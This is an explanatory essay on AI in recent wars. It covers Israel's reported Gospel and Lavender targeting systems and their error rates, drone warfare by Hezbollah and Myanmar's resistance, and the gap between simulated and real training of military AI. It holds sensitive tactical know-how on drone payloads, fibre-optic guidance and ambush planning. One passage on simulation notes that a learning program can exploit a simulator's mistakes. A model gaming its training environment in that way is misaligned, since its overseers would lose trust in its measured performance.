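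The political scientist James Scott was more interested in knowledge that people can't easily put into words. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he calls it metis, after a Greek word for practical cunning, and argues that it comes from long experience of particular conditions. A captain can cross an ocean using general rules of navigation, but near a harbour a local pilot takes over. Scott also suggests testing how well a neighbourhood's layout protects it from outside control by asking whether a stranger would need a local guide to get around.

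Sensors should be better at collecting passing facts than at collecting metis, the practical knowledge people gain from living in a place. A drone can report a broken bridge within minutes. But neighbours rarely discuss on the phone what they all take for granted, such as which families avoid each other, so an army could record every call and still not learn it.

Residents don't always tell an army what they know. Stathis Kalyvas, who studied villages in the Greek civil war of the 1940s, argues in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that whether people inform depends largely on which side can protect or punish them. Many inform where one side is clearly stronger but its enemies are still present. Where the sides are evenly matched, most people keep quiet, because either side could take revenge. An army therefore learns least from residents in places it doesn't control. Some of what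 it hears is also false, because some informers are settling private quarrels.

Hamas, the Islamist movement that led the 7 October attack, had governed Gaza since 2007, and informing on it was dangerous. ACLED's *Gaza after two years* (2025) counts around 400 people killed in violence between Palestinians since the war began, including some accused of collaborating with Israel.

### The case for watching instead

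Local people can also be wrong, because they see little beyond their own street and hear gossip. Phone records cover a whole city and can link people who never meet in public. Members of secret organisations also hide their membership from neighbours, so an outsider with the records might identify a member when nobody else in his building knows.

Yossi Sariel made a bold version of this argument in a book he wrote before taking command of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. According to The Washington Post, he concluded that within five years AI could replace 80% of the intelligence analysts who specialised in foreign languages.

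Gaza suited mass surveillance because it is small and mostly flat. Israel monitored its 2.3 million people through intercepted messages, drones and underground vibration sensors. Blaise Misztal of JINSA, whom Israeli intelligence briefed in 2021, recalls that officers believed they had "a very good picture of what was happening inside".

Israel's mass surveillance failed to prevent the 7 October attack, though not for lack of data. The Washington Post reports that an experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border but could not get a meeting with Unit 8200's top commanders in time. Two former senior commanders partly blamed the unit's focus on AI. The unit had cut Arabic specialists in favour of engineers and made it harder for junior analysts to raise the alarm.

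### What the Gospel and Lavender were reported to do

A RUSI analyst told Arab News that Israel's air force had run out of targets in Gaza in 2014 and 2021, so the military built up a bank of tens of thousands of targets for the next war. When that bank ran low in late 2023, the military turned to a system called the Gospel. According to The Washington Post, the software combines predictions from hundreds of algorithms and produces coordinates for suspected tunnels, rockets and other targets. An analyst vets each target before a senior officer adds it to the bank.

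One of the algorithms searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging of rocket pits. A former officer said it did a week's work in 30 minutes. This is an example of an outsider noticing something that a passing neighbour might ignore.

Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while the Gospel, Israel's AI targeting system, produced 100 a day, about 730 times as many. Brumfiel (2023) reported in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023. These figures don't measure accuracy, and the military has not published an error rate for the Gospel.

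Lavender rates people, while the Gospel mostly recommends buildings and other sites. In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), six Israeli intelligence officers who took part in AI-assisted targeting said the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a fighter in Hamas or a smaller ally, Islamic Jihad. According to Sariel's book, the features that can raise a score in such a system include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones or addresses often. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 names.

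About two weeks into the war, officers checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged 90% of them correct. The army then let staff use the list without investigating each person. One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted staff when a listed person entered his family's home, where the air force often bombed him. Two of the officers said the rules allowed them to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior fighter.

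If Lavender was wrong about 10% of the 37,000 people it marked, it would have wrongly marked 3,700 people, less than 0.2% of the population. Even a rate that low produces thousands of errors when a system scores almost everyone.

The true number of people wrongly marked could have been higher, because the 90% accuracy figure applied only to the threshold in use when officers took the sample. Officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. In a hypothetical case, a strict threshold gives 20,000 names, of which 90% are correct, and a looser one adds 17,000 more, of which 60% are correct. Overall accuracy then falls to 76%, and the number of people wrongly marked rises from 2,000 to 8,800.

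The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) gives prewar American and Israeli estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members in Hamas's military wing. But if the sample's 90% accuracy held for the full list of 37,000, the list would include 33,300 actual members. Islamic Jihad's thousands of fighters could account for the difference, but Lavender would then have had to find nearly every fighter in Gaza. It seems more likely that the full list was less accurate than the sample, or that it used a broad definition of membership.

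### What is disputed

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently check every target. It later told The Washington Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

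The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is hard to reconcile with a lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. In a recording obtained by +972 Magazine, he describes finding "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranking the results and setting a threshold. He gave the lecture before the war and was describing a system the army had used in 2021. Three people familiar with Israel's systems also described Lavender's scores to The Washington Post. The Guardian's article adds less support because it relies on the same six officers as +972 Magazine.

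It is less certain how carefully people checked the names. The Washington Post's sources said vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. They also said the army had cut the human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, and that some soldiers skipped the check entirely. Practice probably varied between units and from week to week. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautions that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

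### Data that needs a local reader

Some reported errors came from data that was correct but easy to misread. Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and Unit 8200's software could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. An internal audit also found that some of the unit's Arabic tools misinterpreted important slang.

One officer told +972 Magazine that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a fighter gave his phone to someone else, such as a son or brother, and the army then bombed that person at home. The family would have known who was carrying the phone.

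The army also used phones to estimate how many civilians were still in an area. A soldier told The Washington Post that his unit divided the number of phones connected to a nearby tower by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25% or less, software marked the building green and a commander could decide whether to bomb it. Suppose 1,000 people normally live in the district and 200 phones connect, so the formula gives 20%, which is green. If only two in five of the people present have a working phone, 500 people, half the usual population, are still there. Many children have no phone, and a district average also can't show whether the remaining families have gathered in one building. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of Israel's digital tools in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

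War can also change how strongly a clue indicates that someone is a fighter, which is a form of distribution shift. Suppose that before the war half of fighters but only 2% of other people had recently changed address. A change of address would then multiply the odds that someone was a fighter by 25. If bombing then drove 80% of both groups from their homes, a change of address would no longer affect the odds. Unit 8200 reportedly adjusted Lavender during the first weeks of the war, so its engineers may have corrected for some of this shift.

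### Who decides that someone is a fighter?

A model that infers who is a fighter has to learn from earlier judgements by intelligence officers, who may themselves have relied on a rumour, an old file or an informer with a grudge. Membership of a secret organisation isn't visible, so people can't check these training labels the way they can check a tank recogniser's, by walking up to the vehicle.

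One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and applied it to civil defence workers. These rescue crews worked for the Hamas-run government, so many of their calls and contacts presumably overlapped with those of Hamas members. A model trained on data that labels them as fighters will give high scores to other people with similar contacts. Officers said Lavender did flag police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives.

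A test can miss this error if the people checking the results use the same loose definition. If they approve 90 of 100 names, but 15 of those 90 are rescue workers or police, the reported accuracy is 90% even though only 75 of the 100 are fighters. A sample taken only from the list also can't show how many fighters the system missed.

Bombing a suspect rarely reveals whether he was a fighter, because a man killed at home may have nothing on him that shows it. ACLED counted about 1,100 operatives killed between March and September 2025, including political figures and members of other groups, while Israel claimed more than 2,100. If an army recorded everyone it meant to kill as a confirmed fighter and trained its next model on those records, the model would learn from past misidentifications as if they were correct. There is no public evidence on whether Israel did this.

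### What stayed hidden in Gaza

Israel raised its estimate of the length of Hamas's tunnel network from 250 miles to as many as 450 (about 720 kilometres) after heavy ground fighting in the southern city of Khan Younis, JNS reports. An Israeli source quoted in Legal Insurrection's *Israel ‘Racing Against Time’ to Destroy Gaza Terror Tunnels* admitted that the military had not understood the size of the network.

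In Israel Hayom's *Beneath Gaza, Israel's war with Hamas has only begun* (2026), two Israeli officers describe searching for tunnels. One says intelligence provides an assessment but not exactly where a tunnel starts or ends, so troops have to find it. The first two shafts soldiers blew up turned out to belong to farmers' water pumps. In Rafah, a city on the Egyptian border, troops found about 200 tunnels along nine kilometres, sometimes one beneath another. Most Gazans presumably didn't know the whole network either, since Hamas had reason to hide it from them.

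Any estimate of the percentage of tunnels destroyed is unreliable because the total is uncertain. According to Legal Insurrection, Israeli officials first believed they had destroyed about 75% of the tunnels and later revised that to about 25%. The estimated length of the network would have had to triple to explain this revision on its own, but it less than doubled. Officials had probably also counted some tunnels as destroyed that Hamas could still use or repair.

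In October 2025, after two years of war, Defence Minister Israel Katz said 60% of Hamas's tunnels still existed, Israel National News reported. The military said it had concentrated on tunnels used for attack, command and weapons production and had destroyed the vast majority of those, according to Report.az's *Israeli defense minister says 60% of Hamas tunnels are still intact*. It had also left some tunnels alone because hostages might be inside, so a lack of knowledge about the tunnels explains only part of the 60%.

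More recent figures cover only parts of Gaza. In July 2026 Katz said 83% of the tunnels had been destroyed in the area behind the Yellow Line, the boundary of Israeli control since the October 2025 ceasefire, according to Ynet's *Katz in security assessment*. The military destroyed 26 kilometres of tunnels there during the ceasefire, according to the Jerusalem Post's *IDF destroyed 26 kilometers of Gaza tunnels east of Yellow Line*. On 1 December the military said it had dismantled about 60 kilometres of tunnels around Khan Younis, according to JNS's *IDF* (2026). None of these figures measures how much of the tunnel network remains under the part of Gaza that Hamas still controls.

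Hostages were even harder to find. Israeli troops rescued eight of them alive during the war, while negotiated deals freed well over a hundred. This was partly because of poor intelligence and partly because a cornered captor could kill a hostage before rescuers arrived. One of the officers told Israel Hayom that some houses were still standing because the army had avoided striking near hostages, so it evidently had some idea where they were. The army also spent a year and a half searching for the body of Hadar Goldin, a soldier killed in 2014, and covered ten kilometres of tunnel, one concrete slab at a time, but it was Hamas that eventually handed the body over.

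Small groups of fighters also often reappeared in areas the army had cleared, according to observers cited by DW. Israel besieged large areas of northern Gaza from October 2024 until a ceasefire the following January, but ACLED found that Hamas regrouped there and killed more than 50 soldiers with explosives and in clashes. Israel scanned displaced people's faces at checkpoints, but ACLED says Israel could not thoroughly screen everyone leaving combat zones. Whistleblowers cited by the Lieber Institute say the face-scanning system wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants.

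The ruins make new digging hard to recognise. One officer asked how anyone could tell a man clearing sand to recover his belongings from a man starting a tunnel. The army does find some of the digging. Fabian reports in *IDF ends one-day tunnel demolition operation inside Hamas-controlled part of Gaza* that Israeli troops crossed the Yellow Line in November 2026 to demolish part of a tunnel that Hamas was restoring.

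Israel did much better against senior commanders. By September 2025, only one member of Hamas's prewar military council was still in command, according to ACLED. Israel had studied these commanders for years, whereas one of +972 Magazine's sources said it had not routinely tracked junior fighters before the war. Even so, the soldiers who killed Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, in October 2024 found him by chance and did not know who he was.

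### The campaign against Hezbollah

Israel's strongest intelligence success came in Lebanon. After the 2006 war, in which Hezbollah kept firing rockets to the end, Israel spent 18 years studying the organisation. On 17 September 2024 thousands of Hezbollah's pagers exploded, and its walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The blasts killed dozens of people, including at least two children, and wounded about 3,000. On 27 September Israeli aircraft bombed an underground headquarters in Beirut and killed Hassan Nasrallah, Hezbollah's leader for 32 years. Other strikes that summer and autumn killed most of its top military commanders.

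The pager attack relied on infiltration. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, used front companies to sell Hezbollah pagers with explosives hidden in the batteries. Hezbollah wanted pagers because it feared that Israel was tracking its mobile phones. Israel did not need a model to identify the group's members, because Hezbollah handed out the devices itself, though not only to fighters.

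Agents also helped Israel find the leaders. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Israel had recruited people to plant listening devices in Hezbollah's bunkers. Israel's target files had grown from just under 200 at the end of the 2006 war to tens of thousands. The Financial Times reported in September 2024 that Hezbollah had exposed itself by sending fighters to Syria's civil war, where it recruited quickly and published posters of its dead with personal details. The newspaper also described algorithms that searched images for small changes, such as a new vent above a tunnel.

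AI appears to have helped analysts sort large amounts of material, but the public accounts don't show how much it contributed to any particular strike. The pagers and the bunker microphones depended on people who had gained access to Hezbollah's suppliers and buildings. Both operations therefore still relied on local knowledge, which these agents supplied to an outside force.

Hezbollah was also an easier target than thousands of junior fighters in Gaza. It had a clear hierarchy, its leaders had to meet, and it bought equipment abroad. Losing those leaders badly damaged Hezbollah, but it fought on for two months until a ceasefire in November 2024. Ynet reported that in July 2026 Katz was still telling Israeli forces to prepare for a long stay in Lebanon.

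## What happens when the local defender has drones and AI too?

Hezbollah went back to war with Israel on 2 March 2026 without most of its old commanders and with far fewer rockets. After a ceasefire in mid-April that neither side fully kept, its main weapon against Israeli troops in southern Lebanon was a drone that cost $300 to $400. In such a war, the defenders know the ground and also have guided weapons, so the usual picture of a high-tech army facing people with only nets and cellars doesn't fit.

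Small drones have spread quickly because fighters can build them from parts sold for hobbies, photography and farming. Peterson (2026), in *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine's Drone War*, argues that precision strikes are no longer limited to well-funded national militaries, and lists Myanmar, Colombia and Mexico among the places where methods from Ukraine have appeared. Trained models can spread even faster, since anyone with an internet connection can download one.

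Local fighters sometimes attack rather than defend, and they still have their local knowledge when they do. In southern Lebanon, Hezbollah attacks ground that the Israeli army holds, and in Myanmar, resistance groups besiege army bases.

### What AI could add to local knowledge

A drone crew with local knowledge has a better idea of where to look. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone takes one minute to search a square kilometre, and that a truck stops for 10 minutes to unload somewhere in a forest of 100 square kilometres. Searching the whole forest takes 100 minutes, so the crew has a 10% chance of flying over the truck while it is there. If the crew knows that trucks can reach only five of the clearings, it can return to each one about every five minutes and is sure to fly over the truck.

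Software that watches the video also raises fewer false alarms when the defender knows where to point the camera. The detector in the earlier examples catches 90% of targets and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. On a main road with 10 army trucks among 1,000 vehicles, only 31% of its flags are correct. On a forest track that villagers have stopped using, with 10 army trucks and 10 other vehicles, 98% of its flags are correct.

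Defenders planning an ambush can run a program that uses an elevation map to list the bends where a hidden team would see a convoy first. A richer enemy can run the same program on the same map. Someone who drives the road also knows which bends flood, forcing trucks to slow down, and which have a path out.

A drone crew that has flown over a valley can reuse the video as a map for camera-based navigation and as training data. Maven's models did much worse in the Philippines than in Afghanistan, but a local group can train its models on video of its own hills in every season. It may have few pictures of the enemy's vehicles at first, but it can collect more by filming the roads it already watches.

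Local defenders already have drones, but their use of AI is still mostly a possibility. Analysts who describe the drones of Hezbollah and the Myanmar resistance credit human pilots, and there is not yet clear evidence that trained models have spread to such groups as drones have.

### Hezbollah's drones on a cable

Hezbollah's most common attack drone trails a glass fibre about as thick as dental floss, which carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Mallo, Shalev and Liebermann (2026), in *Hezbollah deploys a potent new weapon designed to evade Israeli detection*, cite an Israeli military source who said the fibre could reach 15 kilometres or more. The drone sends no radio signal that soldiers could jam or trace back to the pilot. The fibre also works behind hills that would block a radio link. In Ukraine, terminal guidance uses AI to deal with much the same problem of jammed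 or blocked radio links.

Hezbollah's drone crews launch from civilian homes and sometimes from underground, away from areas where Israeli troops operate, according to the *Special Report* (2026) by the Alma Center, an Israeli research centre. An observation drone first finds a target. A commander then approves the strike and a second drone carries it out, a process slow enough to make moving targets hard to hit, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Hezbollah’s Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* (2026). Stracquadanio (2026), in *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon*, lists deep familiarity with the terrain among Hezbollah's advantages. This is plausible, since a pilot flying low between buildings benefits from knowing them, but nobody has measured how much it helps.

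The Alma Center counted more than 80 drones launched over several weeks in the spring. About 15 hit, killing four soldiers and a civilian. The hit rate was at most about 19%, similar to the 10–20% that CSIS reported for drones without AI guidance in Ukraine. At $400 a drone, each hit cost a little over $2,100, not counting observation drones and training.

Later counts differ widely. The Insider's *An unmanned army* gives 214 attacks by first-person-view drones in Lebanon between March and July 2026, compared with none in October and November 2024. In August, Crissy's *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* (2026) reported that Hezbollah had claimed more than 70 explosive-drone attacks since March. The lower figure looks out of date, because Long War Journal's *Israeli forces face challenges as Hezbollah ramps up use of FPV drones* (2026) cites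 a count of 73 claims by 25 April.

These drones caused most Israeli military deaths in Lebanon between the April ceasefire and mid-June, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The total was small compared with deaths in the war in Ukraine. A soldier quoted in Ynet's *Hezbollah's nighttime FPV drones raise alarm in IDF* said 15 people had died during the ceasefire.

Israeli units began moving at night to avoid the drones. Hezbollah then fitted some drones with thermal cameras, despite the extra weight, and killed soldiers at night too. The Israeli army hung nets over vehicles and cut back its use of bulldozers and excavators, which had become easy targets.

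David Gendelman, an Israeli military expert, told The Insider that the larger Israeli army adapted more slowly than Hezbollah because it had to change equipment and training everywhere a drone might strike, while Hezbollah could start attacking with a few drones. The army had studied Ukraine for years and written recommendations, but had put almost none of them into practice before the war. Gendelman expects countermeasures to eventually neutralise most of the threat, but not all of it.

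The drones did not stop Israeli operations. One brigade team spent eight months in southern Lebanon and, by the military's count reported by JNS, destroyed about 3,500 sites and killed some 400 fighters. This is hard to reconcile with an estimate, which The Insider reported without naming a source, that drones had cut Israel's offensive capabilities by up to 80%. Israel agreed in June to leave some areas but kept troops in others. The Institute for the Study of War thinks Hezbollah, which reportedly has at least 90 drone operators in the south, is unlikely to force a withdrawal at its current scale. Hezbollah's leaders are counting on Israeli casualties to wear down public support, so the drones could have a political effect even if they don't win the campaign on the ground.

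### Iran's use of AI

Iranian officials had spent years advertising AI in their drones, missiles and boats. *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), by Recorded Future, a company that sells threat intelligence, reviews the evidence for January to June 2026 and concludes that AI strengthened Iran's existing doctrine without replacing it. Iran still relied on massed missiles and drones, attacks on shipping and the threat to the Strait of Hormuz.

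The clearest gain was in propaganda. One group whose customers include the Iranian government could make a two-minute video with Lego-style characters in about 24 hours. Iranian diplomatic accounts that posted AI-made memes drew nearly a billion views in 50 days. View counts don't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and the videos didn't protect launchers.

At home, Iran has used FindFace, a Russian face-recognition system, since 2019. The system can also map whom a person meets. Recorded Future judges that the authorities very likely used it against protesters in January 2026, though an internet blackout left little direct evidence. A government that controls the streets can send police to check a match, which is much harder for a foreign army.

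The evidence for AI in Iran's weapons is much weaker. In June 2025 Ukraine shot down an Iranian-designed drone, launched by Russia, that carried an Nvidia AI module and a thermal camera. But no public examination of a downed Iranian drone between 28 February and 1 June 2026 found similar parts. Any such parts may have gone unreported, because governments publish little about the wreckage they collect. Iran's own statements are more informative. Before the war it boasted of AI-enhanced missiles, but in its wartime announcements it praised mass salvos and a hypersonic weapon instead.

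Iran may have had outside help with targeting. In a report cited by Recorded Future, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation said a Chinese company had used AI to tag American and allied military sites in satellite images. Such images are most useful against fixed targets like air bases.

### Myanmar's head start

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, and many local groups took up arms against it. They had no jets or helicopters, so drones became their entire "air force", according to ACLED's *The War From the Sky*. The groups bombed convoys, checkpoints and camps with converted photography and farming drones. *The Growing Drone Wars In Myanmar* (Kannan, 2026) describes how they also used drones in the forests and hills to watch military columns and guide ground assaults.

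The attacks on helicopters are the best example of watching a known route. The army has lost much of its road access to contested areas, so it supplies isolated garrisons by air, and the landing sites near them are predictable. *Myanmar’s resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone* (Midgard OSINT Review, 2026) finds repeated drone attacks on these sites in three regions since 2024. It rates confidence in the pattern as medium and in each claim of damage as low. On 23 June 2026, resistance forces said they had destroyed an Mi-17 helicopter as it prepared to take off, according to *Mi-17 helicopter hit by drone strike in central Myanmar* (Burma News International).

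The damage from the boldest attack is just as uncertain. On 10 September 2026, drones reached an air base near Mandalay, the country's second-largest city. AP's *Myanmar resistance group says it hit a military air base at Mandalay* reports that the resistance said it had killed five military personnel, while state media said security forces had intercepted all six drones. Videos appear to show one drone flying at a parked fighter jet, but they cut out before any impact. The attack still closed the international airport that shares the site.

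*How Myanmar’s War Became the World’s Second Biggest Drone Fight*, from the London School of Economics, ranks the war second only to Ukraine's in the intensity of drone attacks. It concludes that drones have shaped the war's course without determining it alone.

### Jungle, thin air and heat

Drone users have found ways to cope with jungle and high altitude, where many people expected drones to be far less effective, according to StrategyPage's *Drone Jungle Warfare in Ukraine* (2026). Thin air still reduces the load a drone can carry. At a given rotor speed, lift is proportional to air density. The air at 3,000 metres is about a quarter thinner than at sea level, so a drone with its rotors at top speed lifts about a quarter less. If a 2-kilogram drone can lift 4 kilograms at sea level, including its own weight, it can lift only about 3 at that altitude, which cuts its load from 2 kilograms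 to about 1. Hovering at the same total weight also takes about 16% more power, which drains the battery faster.

Heat has a similar but smaller effect. Air at 40°C is about 8% thinner than air at 15°C, which would reduce the same drone's load by roughly 0.3 kilograms.

Jungle leaves hide people from a drone's camera and weaken its radio signal. Controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable avoids the radio problem, but the cable can snag. The drone usually carries the spool, so the fibre settles on the branches rather than dragging through them. A tight turn around a trunk can still catch and snap it, and the pilot then loses control. High winds and crowded airspace can also tangle the cables, according to SAN's *Hezbollah’s new drone tactic exposes a new battlefield threat for Israel*, and Stracquadanio notes that clumsy handling easily damages them.

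A good pilot can also hide a drone's approach behind foliage or against the sun and let the wind mask its sound, as Peterson describes Ukrainian pilots doing.

Terrain also limits the Myanmar army's cheap aircraft. The army drops mortar shells by hand from paramotors (paragliders with a backpack engine) and small gyrocopters. The Independent's *Myanmar military using paramotors and gyrocopters for aerial attacks on civilians* reports that these attacks came in the central lowlands, where flat ground makes low flying practical, and mainly where local militias had few means to shoot back.

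### When the richer side adopts the same tools

The Myanmar resistance lost its lead in drone warfare. By July 2025, jammers and supply problems were crippling its drone fleets, according to Deutsche Welle's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025). ACLED thought 2025 might be the year the military gained a clear advantage, and its researcher said the resistance could not match the army's resources. Centre on Armed Groups' *Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar* attributes the army's progress to a new drone fleet that draws on Russian and Chinese technology. It also found that the resistance's scattered units invented new tactics but had trouble coordinating larger operations.

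The army has since started using small first-person-view drones too. It first used them south of Myawaddy, on the Thai border, on 7 November 2026, according to Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026). Thai warnings had halted the army's conventional shelling after stray shells landed in Thailand.

Jamming can also hurt the army. In September 2026 the Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group, used electronic warfare to bring down the junta's drones as they carried food and ammunition to a besieged base, according to local military sources cited in Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*.

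Israel has a much larger lead over Hezbollah in money and technology than Myanmar's army has over its opponents. Israel's countermeasures include a rifle sight that uses computer vision to lock on to a flying drone and show the soldier when to fire. Drones in the air are comparatively easy for a model to recognize because they have little to hide behind. The Institute for the Study of War urges Israel to use its advantage in AI to prepare for Hezbollah's next drones instead of reacting to the current ones.

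Whether the local side gains more depends largely on who has to move in the open. In an invented example, an army sends 20 trucks a day along known roads, while guerrillas make five vehicle trips a day on changing paths. The guerrillas watch half of the army's trips, the army watches a tenth of the guerrillas' trips, and each side's drones hit a fifth of the vehicles they watch. The army loses two trucks a day, and the guerrillas lose 0.1 vehicles a day. If the army buys enough drones to watch half of the guerrillas' trips, guerrilla losses rise to 0.5 vehicles a day, still a quarter of the army's. But if the army's jammers also cut the guerrillas' hit rate from 20% to 4%, the army loses 0.4 trucks a day, slightly fewer than the guerrillas lose.

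In rough terms, jammers hurt the resistance in Myanmar but were useless against Hezbollah's fibre-optic drones. Hezbollah lost its smuggling route through Syria in December 2024, but it now makes drones in Lebanon, and the parts are sold online, according to NDTV's *Hezbollah's Fibre-optic Drones Pose New Challenge For Israel*.

The two movements also need different things from their drones. Hezbollah is trying to make an occupation too hard to sustain, and a few dozen attacks a day might be enough to do that. The Myanmar resistance has to capture and hold bases while jets bomb it from heights its small drones can't reach.

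More capable AI could reduce the local side's advantage in this example. Models that search more video would let an army watch more of the changing paths, and terminal guidance would protect its drones from jamming. An army that flies over a valley for a year also collects its own local training data.

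## Why do machines trained in simulation struggle on real ground?

Drones and driverless vehicles have to act as well as recognise things, and engineers often teach them to act by trial and error in a simulator. An army that can't fly over a valley for a year can train its machines in a simulated one. Programs trained this way have beaten fighter pilots and racing champions, but there is less evidence that the training works in settings closer to a battlefield.

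### Millions of cheap attempts

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score and adjusts its weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe a program that the American defence company Lockheed Martin built to fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. It set the throttle and control surfaces 50 times per simulated second. It scored when the enemy was inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet:

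damage per second = (3,000 − d) ÷ 2,500

An enemy at 500 feet therefore took damage twice as fast as one at 1,750 feet.

A program that steers at random almost never lines up such a shot, so at first it has no scores to learn from. The engineers added smaller rewards, such as points for turning the nose towards the enemy. They also started many practice fights with one aircraft already in the other's sights, a setup nobody could safely repeat thousands of times with real jets. A training run took tens of thousands of fights against thirty opponents and copies of the program.

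Modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025). They also detect exactly when a simulated robot hits a wall and can instantly return it to the start. A real robot may not detect the collision, may break, and needs someone to carry it back.

### What the simulator leaves out

Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference between a simulated and a real environment the reality gap. They distinguish it from the performance gap, which is how much a program's results change between the two. A vehicle that completes 95% of its simulated routes and 70% of its real ones has a performance gap of 25 percentage points.

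Friction varies from one patch of ground to the next, and debris disturbs a wheel unpredictably. Simulators usually ignore these effects or replace them with simple random noise. They also tend to leave out worn parts, drops in battery voltage and the full complexity of turbulent air. Mud is especially hard to model because it deforms under a wheel, alternates between gripping the wheel and letting it slip, and changes with every vehicle that passes.

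A program can also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If simulated tyres grip wet slopes too well, the program may learn to drive on those slopes at a speed that would roll a real vehicle.

When Pope and colleagues ran the same program on two types of graphics chip, its outputs differed by about a millionth, which was sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. If such an error doubled every second, to use an invented rate, it would be about a million times larger after 20 seconds. The team fixed the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places, but a real field differs from its simulation by far more than a millionth.

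The enemy is even harder to model. *Are You REDy?*, an article about the German military research project GhostPlay, argues that planners often script the enemy according to their own assumptions and so prepare for the wrong fight. It cites Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million American exercise in which Paul Van Riper, who commanded the enemy side, used unconventional tactics to win major victories in the opening hours. The organisers then restarted the exercise and restricted what he could do.

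GhostPlay lets both sides learn from each other instead of using a scripted enemy. One study ran about 1.8 million scenarios in three and a half weeks. Simulated drones that flew low and slowly got past an automated anti-aircraft gun in 4 missions out of 10, and in 8 out of 10 once they had learned to coordinate. These results come entirely from the simulator. A learned enemy is less predictable than a scripted one, but it can use only the actions its programmers included, so it can't borrow a neighbour's van, for example, unless the simulator makes that possible.

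### How engineers narrow the gap

The most common remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulated conditions from one attempt to the next. Engineers might change the friction, the vehicle's weight, the lighting, the sensor noise and the delay before a command takes effect. A program trained on everything from ice to dry gravel is more likely to manage a real track that falls in between. However, it may also be too cautious, driving too slowly on gravel because it must always allow for ice.

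Engineers can also tune the simulator on real data. They run the trained program on a real machine, compare the results with the simulator's predictions, correct the simulator and train the program again. Where the physics is too complicated to correct by hand, they can train a second model to predict the simulator's errors. One team cited by Aljalbout and colleagues did this for the aerodynamic forces on fast-flying drones.

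These methods can work very well without a perfect simulator. For example, four-legged robots trained in simulation have walked reliably over difficult terrain. But randomisation, like synthetic training images, covers only the conditions that someone thought to include, so a simulator may include mud of every depth but no tripwires. Tuning also requires data from the right kind of ground, which an army can collect more easily if it already holds that ground.

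### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

The most controlled test was a 2020 DARPA contest. *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* (Host, 2020) reported that Heron Systems' program beat a US Air Force pilot 5–0 in simulated F-16s on 20 August. Lockheed's program, which came second of eight entrants, also beat a graduate of the Air Force's elite weapons course 5–0.

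The programs had a large advantage in information, which led C4ISRNET to call the conditions unrealistic. Pope and colleagues confirm that the simulator supplied the enemy's position, speed and orientation without sensor noise. The Next Web (2020) reported a DARPA official's remark that simulation is "doomed to succeed". The contest showed that a program could outfly an expert when it knew exactly where the enemy was, but did not test whether the program could find the enemy.

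DARPA then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly with safety pilots on board. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, said the first flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulated results, according to the Australian magazine ADBR. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. It is unclear how many of those changes corrected errors from the simulator.

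In 2023 an AI flew the X-62A in dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never had to take over from the AI during these fights. That is strong evidence that skills learned in simulation can transfer to a real aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) did not name a winner, so it is much less clear whether the AI was the better pilot.

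In April 2026, the AI carried out 27 intercepts over eight flights using a real sensor, an infrared pod that detects the heat of other aircraft (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes this as a move from simulated target data to live data. The target was a training jet in open sky, so the flights did not test whether the AI could detect a vehicle under trees.

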